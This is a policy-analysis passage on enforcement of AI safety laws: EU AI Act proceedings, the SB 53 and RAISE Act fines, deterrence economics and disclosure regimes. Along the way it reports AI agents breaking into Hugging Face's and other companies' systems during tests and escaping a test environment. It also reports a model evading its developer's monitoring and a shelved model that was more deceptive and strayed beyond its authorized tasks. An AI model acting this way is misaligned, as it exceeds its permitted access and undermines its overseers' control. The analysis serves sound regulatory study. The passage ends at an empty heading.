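Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Both could be true if the notification arrived after the post. If OpenAI did notify the EU, the European rules led to an official report of an incident that California's OES considered below its threshold.

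The Commission's public tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement.

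OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October, so they may have been a second round.

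On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc, however, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine.

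#### Does the Act cover internal tests?

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to overcome Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the summer's incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

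The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Although the agents reached the real world, they escaped by accident, so the phrase fits their case poorly.

The Commission has a better argument if a model involved was already on the European market, because the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches that market. In OpenAI's case, this would depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe when it took part in the attack. The unreleased research model is a harder case, although people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to make if the company had learned something about its released models from the test and failed to act on it.

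Timing also complicates a fine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers, did not. A fine for what happened that month would be open to challenge as retroactive punishment. A fine for a failure that continued after August 2, or for a misleading reply to a later request, would be much easier to defend.

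### Dialogue, pressure and capacity

The AI Office has good reasons to prefer dialogue to formal requests. Engineers may discuss a problem more openly if they do not expect what they say to be used as evidence, and regulators need those discussions because the methods for controlling frontier models are still developing. Lawyers are more likely to have checked the answer to a formal request for anything damaging.

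The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient even after very public incidents, which shows the limits of informal dialogue. A provider also risks less by answering incompletely in such a dialogue than in response to a request under Article 91, because the fines for incomplete information are tied most clearly to those requests.

Before August, civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, without neglecting biological risks just because there had been no visible warning. Christoph adds that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

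The two approaches are compatible, because a company has more reason to be candid in a dialogue if it expects an evasive answer to lead to a formal request. The requests in August and October made that expectation credible. The Commission has not yet shown that it would evaluate a model over its provider's objections or restrict one that Europeans use every day.

Staffing may limit how much the Commission can use these powers. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed another 38, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is far more relevant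 expertise than California's OES is known to have. But the AI Office also supervises many chatbots and other AI systems. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The AI Office can bring in outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise on testing models. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office has also sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

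Any large fine would probably also cause a trade dispute, since most of the leading providers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed action under the AI Act. European businesses have pushed for a stronger response. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face hack with silence.

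The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it can open cases quickly but takes years to conclude them. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, four months after the law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, by which time the models involved would probably be long out of use.

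## Penalty ceilings measured against developers' revenue

The European Commission's €120 million fine against X is more than a hundred times the most California can collect for one violation of SB 53. Much of that difference comes from the *penalty ceiling*, the largest fine a law allows. The state laws set the ceiling in dollars, so it stays the same however large a developer grows, while the EU sets it as a percentage of turnover.

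| Law or bill | Penalty ceiling |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model; 30% for a repeat offense |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft with agreed amendments | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger; $10 million for repeating the worst kind of violation |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a later one |
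| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How the state figures fell

SB 1047 would have capped its fine at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the fine would have applied if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so the ceiling would have started at about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offense. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model, the ceiling would have been $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat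 offense.

The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 replaced this formula with three tiers, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The maximum penalty would have been $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and a first offender could have avoided it by fixing the problem within 30 days. The maximum would have risen to $100,000 if the developer knew about the violation or the violation created such a risk. If both were true, it would have been $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for any repeat.

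By September the bill had a single ceiling of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This lowered the maximum only for repeated violations of the worst kind, although the committee described it as a cut from $10 million and called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. For a knowing violation that created no material risk, the ceiling rose from $100,000 in the July draft to $1 million in the enacted law. The higher ceiling would apply to OpenAI if it knowingly broke its framework, without creating material risk, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

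The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the increase at the lower end, complaining of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asking for 60 days to correct mistakes. They overstated the fine, since $1 million is the maximum and a court would have to consider how minor the error was. They were right, however, that the final act gives developers no time to correct errors.

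New York's original penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Hochul negotiated the fines down by 90%. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) describe aggressive lobbying by technology companies and call the remaining stakes "modest". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the cut as part of bringing the act closer to California's law. The amended clause also omits the injunction, which may matter more to a large developer than the money because, unlike a $1 million fine, it can delay a product.

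### What $1 million means to a developer

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it earns California's $1 million maximum for one violation in about eight minutes and New York's $3 million maximum in about 23. As a share of a year's revenue at the same rate, the $1 million fine is equivalent to about $1.50 for a person with an income of $100,000 a year.

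Despite its revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A $1 million fine would have increased that loss by less than 0.2%.

The ceiling has shrunk quickly relative to developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. When Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of that quarter, the $1 million ceiling equaled about an hour and a half of the company's revenue. Neither state law adjusts its fines for inflation or revenue growth.

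A fixed fine takes a larger share of revenue from a smaller company. For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours' worth. That share is 136 times what it would be for Anthropic at the third-quarter rate.

### The EU ceiling lags behind growth

The European Commission calculates the 3% ceiling from worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year". For a fine imposed in 2026, that year is 2025 if the company's financial year is the calendar year. In the table below, Alphabet's revenue comes from its annual results and OpenAI's from press reports. Anthropic's is a rough estimate based on its third quarter of 2025.

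| Developer | 2025 revenue | EU ceiling for a fine in 2026 | California's $1 million as a share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | About $403 billion | About $12.1 billion | 0.0002% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | About $390 million | 0.008% |
| Anthropic | About $5 billion | About $150 million | 0.02% |

The revenue used to calculate a penalty ceiling can lag far behind a developer's current revenue, as it does for Anthropic. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. The $150 million ceiling is 0.2% of that, or less than one day's revenue.

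The growth rates in Anthropic's filing imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue at least matches the third quarter's, the year's total will exceed $50 billion. The ceiling for a fine in January 2027 would then be about $1.5 billion, ten times the ceiling in December 2026.

This assumes that "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it normally does in EU competition law. If so, slow proceedings against a growing company raise the ceiling. The ceiling for a fine imposed in early 2029 for conduct in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2028. The lag helps a developer mainly when the Commission acts fast.

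Article 101 also doesn't specify whether a provider's turnover includes its parent company's. Competition law usually counts the whole group, and the Commission would probably argue for the same approach. Including the parent's turnover could raise the ceiling by billions of euros for a laboratory that has little revenue but belongs to a large group.

The €15 million alternative matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million. In theory, the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €50 million up to 30% of that amount, though the fine would have to be proportionate.

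### When does a fine deter?

Economists since Gary Becker, who published the standard model in 1968, have compared what an offender expects to pay with what it expects to gain. In its simplest form, a fine deters a breach if

*p × n × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *n* is the number of violations, *F* is the fine for each, and *G* is the company's gain from the breach.

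Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to run a test that would delay a new model by a week, and it considers skipping the test. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- The developer earns revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, about $1.29 billion a week.
- The new model would raise revenue by 5% from the day of its release.
- Half of the extra revenue remains after the cost of running the model.
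- The developer never recovers the sales it loses during the delay.
- There is a 20% chance that an authority discovers the breach, proves it and obtains the maximum fine.

The gain from skipping the test is $1.29 billion × 5% × 50%, or about $32.3 million.

| Authority | Maximum for one violation | Expected fine at 20% | Violations needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $200,000 | 162 |
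| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | $200,000 | 55 |
| European Commission, on 2025 turnover | $150 million | $30 million | 2 |
| European Commission, on 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 1 |

The result for California would hold even if the assumed revenue were much too high. A developer certain to pay $1 million would still profit from skipping the test if the new model added more than about 0.15% to revenue. The EU result depends more on the assumptions, because the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum fine and might not treat one skipped test as an infringement.

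A week's delay would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million a year about $240,000, so by the same test California's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 24%. The penalty can therefore deter the smallest companies it covers, but those with the most revenue can treat it as a minor expense.

#### How likely is a penalty?

No court had imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so any value for *p* is a guess. Limited staff and confidential incident reports both reduce *p*. The state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to an analysis of the September 2 version of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The department said it could not absorb this cost, which equals about two maximum fines a year, without new funding. Its estimate included handling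 incident reports, which the final act assigned to the Office of Emergency Services.

#### Cheap and expensive duties

Many of the duties in SB 53 cost little to meet. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and filing an incident report takes less. A developer gains little by neglecting these duties, especially since the public cannot see the incident reports, so a modest fine may be enough to enforce them.

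SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to deter developers from breaking commitments that could delay a release, interrupt training or require a new monitoring system, which are also the commitments most likely to prevent harm. The same maximum applies to a late document and a reckless breach of a safety commitment, although a court should impose far less for the late document. It is one-thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that the act uses in its definition of catastrophic risk.

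### What counts as one violation?

The penalty clause, in Public.Law's copy, sets a ceiling of $1 million "per violation" but doesn't define a violation. The total penalty could depend more on how violations are counted than on the $1 million ceiling.

Suppose a developer skips a promised test for two models and falsely writes in both system cards that it ran the test. The cards stay online for 90 days, and 100,000 Californians read them.

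| Way of counting | Violations | Penalty ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 2 | $2 million |
| Each skipped test and each false statement | 4 | $4 million |
| Each day, for each model | 180 | $180 million |
| Each reader | 100,000 | $100 billion |

The wording best supports four violations. The clause refers to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident", which suggests a separate violation for each. Breaches of a framework are harder to count, because a court could find one violation for each model, one for each skipped step, or one for a whole period of noncompliance.

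SB 53 does not state that each day of a violation counts separately, which seriously weakens the case for counting by the day. The legislature did include that rule in California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires tools for detecting AI-generated content and comes just before SB 53 in the same code. That act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, so a year-long violation could cost $1.8 million, more than the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

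#### How California courts have counted

Courts have faced the same question under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its companion law on false advertising. Their answers depend on the kind of misconduct:

- **By victim.** In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false claims, not the number of false claims.
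- **By reader or customer.** In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court held that a newspaper advertisement was at least one violation, with more for the people who read it or responded to it. It refused to assume that every subscriber had read it.
- **By day.** In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties for misleading price comparisons on a website. The trial judge had counted the days on which they appeared.

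The judge in the Johnson & Johnson case took the same flexible approach, counting each misleading brochure as a violation. The attorney general could cite *Overstock* in a case over a false system card, since both involve a misleading page that stays online.

But those laws allow at most $2,500 per violation, so a court has to count many violations to reach a penalty that matters to a large company. At $1 million each, counting the same way produces absurdly large totals, so a judge would probably count fewer violations or set a tiny amount for each.

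The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the total. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), which concerned a $14.8 million penalty for handing out free cigarettes, the California Supreme Court said that whether a fine is excessive depends on the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't pay, but if its breach hurt nobody, it could argue that a $180 million penalty was disproportionate.

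A typical case might therefore involve a few violations. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the attorney general could try to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, made a misleading statement about it, and failed to publish a justification for a material change. Those claims partly depend on inconsistent readings of the framework, so the state would be unlikely to win all three. If it did, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or about two hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

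Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* allows a higher fine of $3 million "per subsequent violation" but does not explain what makes a violation subsequent. If a violation only has to come after another one, four violations in a single lawsuit could cost $10 million. If the developer must first have lost a case, the ceiling for the same lawsuit might be $4 million.

### Costs beyond the fine

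Defenders of the state laws can reply that a company sued by an attorney general has to pay legal fees as well as any fine. Ten lawyers who each bill 1,000 hours at $1,000 an hour would cost it $10 million. The company would normally pay those fees even if it won, but they equal 78 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

Disclosure of internal documents is a bigger threat to developers than the penalties. Messages in which staff discussed whether to skip a test may become public during a lawsuit, and other regulators or private plaintiffs may then ask for them. A judge can seal trade secrets, but evidence that managers ignored a warning would be harder to seal.

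The low ceiling weakens this threat, because a company that fears disclosure can offer to settle for the full penalty before it hands over much evidence. Paying a few million dollars to avoid disclosure would be a bargain. The attorney general could refuse and insist on reforms or a public account of the facts, but would have to spend years of staff time on a case worth very little money.

A court's finding of fault could also hurt a company more than the fine. A later plaintiff might be able to rely on the finding without proving the same facts again. If the company repeated the conduct, it would find it harder to claim good faith, and a court could treat the new violation as more severe. But the fine for a repeat offender would still be small, since even New York's $3 million maximum is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

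Publicly traded companies have another reason to avoid such a finding, since they must tell investors about material lawsuits. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. A $1 million penalty would hardly be material by itself, but a ruling that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk might be. Companies can often avoid such a ruling by settling without admitting fault. Whether customers and investors would react strongly enough to change a developer's behavior depends on the damage to its reputation rather than the size of the fine.

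### Two fines for broken privacy promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought two cases that resemble a dispute under SB 53, because each concerned a company's statements about its own practices.

In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, in violation of an earlier privacy settlement. Google did not admit fault. The penalty was then the FTC's largest for violating one of its orders, and it equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. Ten years later, Google paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that it had misled users about location tracking. The record fine and public accusation in 2012 did not keep Google from facing similar claims again, but the cases involved different products, so they don't prove that a larger fine would have prevented the later conduct.

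In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had broken a 2012 order against misleading users about their privacy. The fine was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, a share three times the EU's ceiling for general-purpose AI models. Nine percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $6 billion. The FTC could seek such a sum because federal law allowed more than $40,000 for each violation of an order, and Facebook had hundreds of millions of users.

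Facebook's share price rose when news of the expected fine came out, partly because investors had feared worse. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the board, an outside assessor and regular certifications of compliance by CEO Mark Zuckerberg. These terms let the FTC check the company's conduct after it paid. In 2023 the agency accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of not fully complying with them, which Meta disputed.

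## Reputational pressure and its limits

A developer that can ignore a $1 million fine may still worry about losing customers. In the earlier example, skipping the promised test would not be worth the risk if exposure cost the developer just 0.5% of a year's sales. Supporters of disclosure laws hope publicity will threaten developers with such losses.

Publication causes a reputational loss only if somebody reads the disclosure, compares it with the company's conduct or a rival's disclosure, cares about the difference, and can impose consequences on the company. The Midas Project met all but the last of these conditions when it accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. It had read the documents and found a discrepancy, but it could put pressure on OpenAI only by persuading journalists and the attorney general to take an interest.

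### Who can make a developer pay?

Individual customers have the least reason to read a safety framework. A catastrophe could hurt people whichever chatbot they used, so someone who gives up a product she likes for safety gets almost none of the benefit. Business customers can do more because they can question a developer before signing a contract. But a bank is more likely to ask whether a model will leak its files than whether the model evaded monitoring in a laboratory.

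Investors in a private company can ask for confidential information before they invest, so they may know far more than customers. But they also lose money when a safety test delays a product. Shareholders in a listed company usually see only what it publishes. They can sell at any time but can't always outvote management. At Alphabet and Meta, for example, the founders hold shares with ten votes each.

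Employees see the most of what a laboratory does, and its senior researchers are hard to replace. If several of them leave over a broken promise, a rival may gain their expertise. But many employees own shares in the laboratory, so they lose money if they damage it. Those who resign in protest also won't be there to object the next time.

An insurer can demand information about a developer's safeguards and charge more if they seem inadequate. But it can also refuse to cover the risk, and then it has no reason to check how well the developer manages it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including W. R. Berkley were seeking permission from American regulators to exclude claims involving AI.

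Legislators can apply the strongest pressure, because they can change the law. Less than five months after the Hugging Face hack, California had a bill, the ASSURE Act, that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the laboratories. But legislators learned about the hack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from a document that SB 53 required.

### Evidence from other disclosure laws

#### Restaurant grades

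Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Starting in January 1998, the county gave each restaurant a hygiene grade card after its next inspection. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

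Later research cast doubt on the hospital figure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was already falling when the cards appeared. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". It disappeared when they corrected the model. They did not retest the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

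Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene there too. That would explain the result only if the grades helped neighboring counties about as much as Los Angeles itself, which seems unlikely.

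The evidence that customers respond to the grades is better. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one alert were less likely to get a second. However, higher grades don't always mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego.

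#### Data breaches

All fifty states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1%.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual provisions by comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before adoption. The basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by only 3–5%, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Requiring companies to disclose even low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by about 5%.

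Fear of losing customers may have had little to do with these results. In 2014 hackers stole about 56 million payment card numbers from the home improvement chain Home Depot. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) followed debit card sales at 302 of its stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. They found no evidence that customers left in larger numbers at the stores near a Lowe's, where angry customers could switch more easily.

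Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% drop. Their estimate of the number of visits is more precise, and makes a difference of more than about 5% unlikely. They also cite an earlier study of a different retailer, whose affected customers did spend less for a while.

Kesari concludes that breach laws work best when they help people protect themselves, for instance by canceling a card. This lesson doesn't apply well to frontier AI, because someone who reads that a model evaded its developer's monitoring can't do much to protect herself.

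#### Toxic chemicals

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. Publication also affected share prices, and companies whose shares fell sharply went on to reduce their emissions.

Later research cast doubt on how much of this the database achieved. Economists compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports suggested that plants were not giving accurate estimates. At oil refineries, the reductions seem to have been largely a byproduct of conventional pollution rules.

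### How frontier AI disclosures compare

| | Restaurant grades | Breach notices | Toxics Release Inventory | Frontier AI disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of comparison | One letter | Low | Quantity of each chemical | Low; each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Who produces the information | Government inspectors | The company | The company | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
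| Who bears the risk | The customer | The customer | Mainly people living nearby | Potentially everyone |
| What a reader can do | Eat elsewhere | Cancel a card, change supplier | Sell shares, press for regulation | Change developer, press for regulation |

Frontier AI disclosures are harder to understand and compare than restaurant grades. A diner can understand an A grade immediately, while a system card can run to hundreds of pages. Two developers may also use "high" for different levels of danger, so a reader can't rank their models without studying both frameworks.

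The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer match, because its figures also come from the companies and most of the harm falls on outsiders. But the inventory uses common units, so investors could see which factory released more lead, and regulators could compare the reports with air monitor readings. California has no comparable independent measurement for frontier models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that shaped SB 53, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". It cited tobacco companies, which publicly emphasized doubt about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. The report called for independent verification of AI companies' claims, but SB 53 leaves outside checks largely to the developers.

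The breach studies offer some encouragement. If notifying regulators does more good than notifying customers, confidential reports to OES or New York's DFS office could be useful even though the public can't read them. But state regulators see many data breaches and can learn from the patterns, while the two AI offices may see very few critical safety incidents because the definition is so narrow.

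### What moved AI developers in 2025 and 2026?

#### The transparency index

Two outside indices try to grade AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

That comparison exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some indicators stricter. The drop in the number of companies that prepared a report for the index, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, is a clearer sign of decline. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed earlier.

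IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that business customers ask more questions. However, none of the three is a leading frontier developer.

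Public pressure best explains the improvement in 2024, when companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in response to the index. The companies' own priorities better explain the decline in 2025, since nothing obliged them to keep responding. The scores predate SB 53 and cover many subjects that it doesn't, so they provide little evidence about the law's effect.

#### The pause pledges

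The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of seven outside experts to grade nine companies on safety. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company engaged with its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its most important finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable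 replacement.

The companies' own assessment of their competition best explains this retreat, which public criticism did not prevent. They have a respectable argument, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify.

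The institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and the law may have encouraged this. But it may also have discouraged unconditional promises, because SB 53 makes them riskier to leave in a framework the statute requires.

#### Staff calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,134 people in the AI industry asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race, The Next Web reported. Mission Local reported that an Anthropic researcher later resigned publicly over safety, and that the company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February.

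Staff opinion may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks that summer, but the Hugging Face hack is a better explanation, since the company used the time to strengthen its safeguards. It held off longer on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The signatories also appealed to the government, not only to their employers. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

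#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a developer canceling a release over safety came in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

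No authority had ordered OpenAI to stop, so its own judgment is the most direct explanation, but it made that judgment under unusual pressure. Its models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, California was investigating, and the AI Office had begun sending formal questions to developers. If OpenAI had released a model that failed its own tests, it would have given any plaintiff strong evidence.

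SB 53's fine probably mattered less than its requirement that developers follow their published frameworks. OpenAI's framework includes a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The act did not require OpenAI to tell the public why it had shelved the model. OpenAI also lost little by shelving it, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

### What a stock-market listing changes

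False statements about safety cost a company much more once its shares trade publicly. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The rule covers private companies too, but shareholders of listed companies can use it more easily. Courts generally presume that people who buy shares in an efficient market rely on the company's public statements, because the share price reflects them. Shareholders can therefore sue together without proving that any of them read a system card. They still have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

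The rules are stricter for the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who can trace their shares to the offering don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. Anthropic's planned listing therefore gives it a strong reason to check every factual claim about safety in its filing.

Alphabet's experience shows how much money is at stake. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed user data on its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, which is 350 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

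Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $100 million in 2019 to settle a similar charge. It had warned in its filings that somebody might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that somebody had. A listed AI developer could make the same mistake by warning that its models "could" escape from a test environment after they had repeatedly done so.

Statements outside financial filings can also lead to fraud claims. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, but let the agency pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. A developer's safety framework is similar but makes more specific claims than most websites do.

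Securities law has large gaps as a safety law, though. It protects investors from deception, so a company may take enormous risks with public safety if it describes them honestly. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously". In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can't use Rule 10b-5 to sue over an omission unless it makes another statement misleading.

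SB 53 partly closes the last gap because it requires a large developer to address its internal use of models in its framework, even if it would rather say nothing. If the developer is a listed company, a false answer could expose it to legal action by shareholders as well as the state. Companies will probably respond with more cautious wording, as lawyers worried about a $350 million settlement look even harder for specific promises to remove.

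### Why the pressure remains weak

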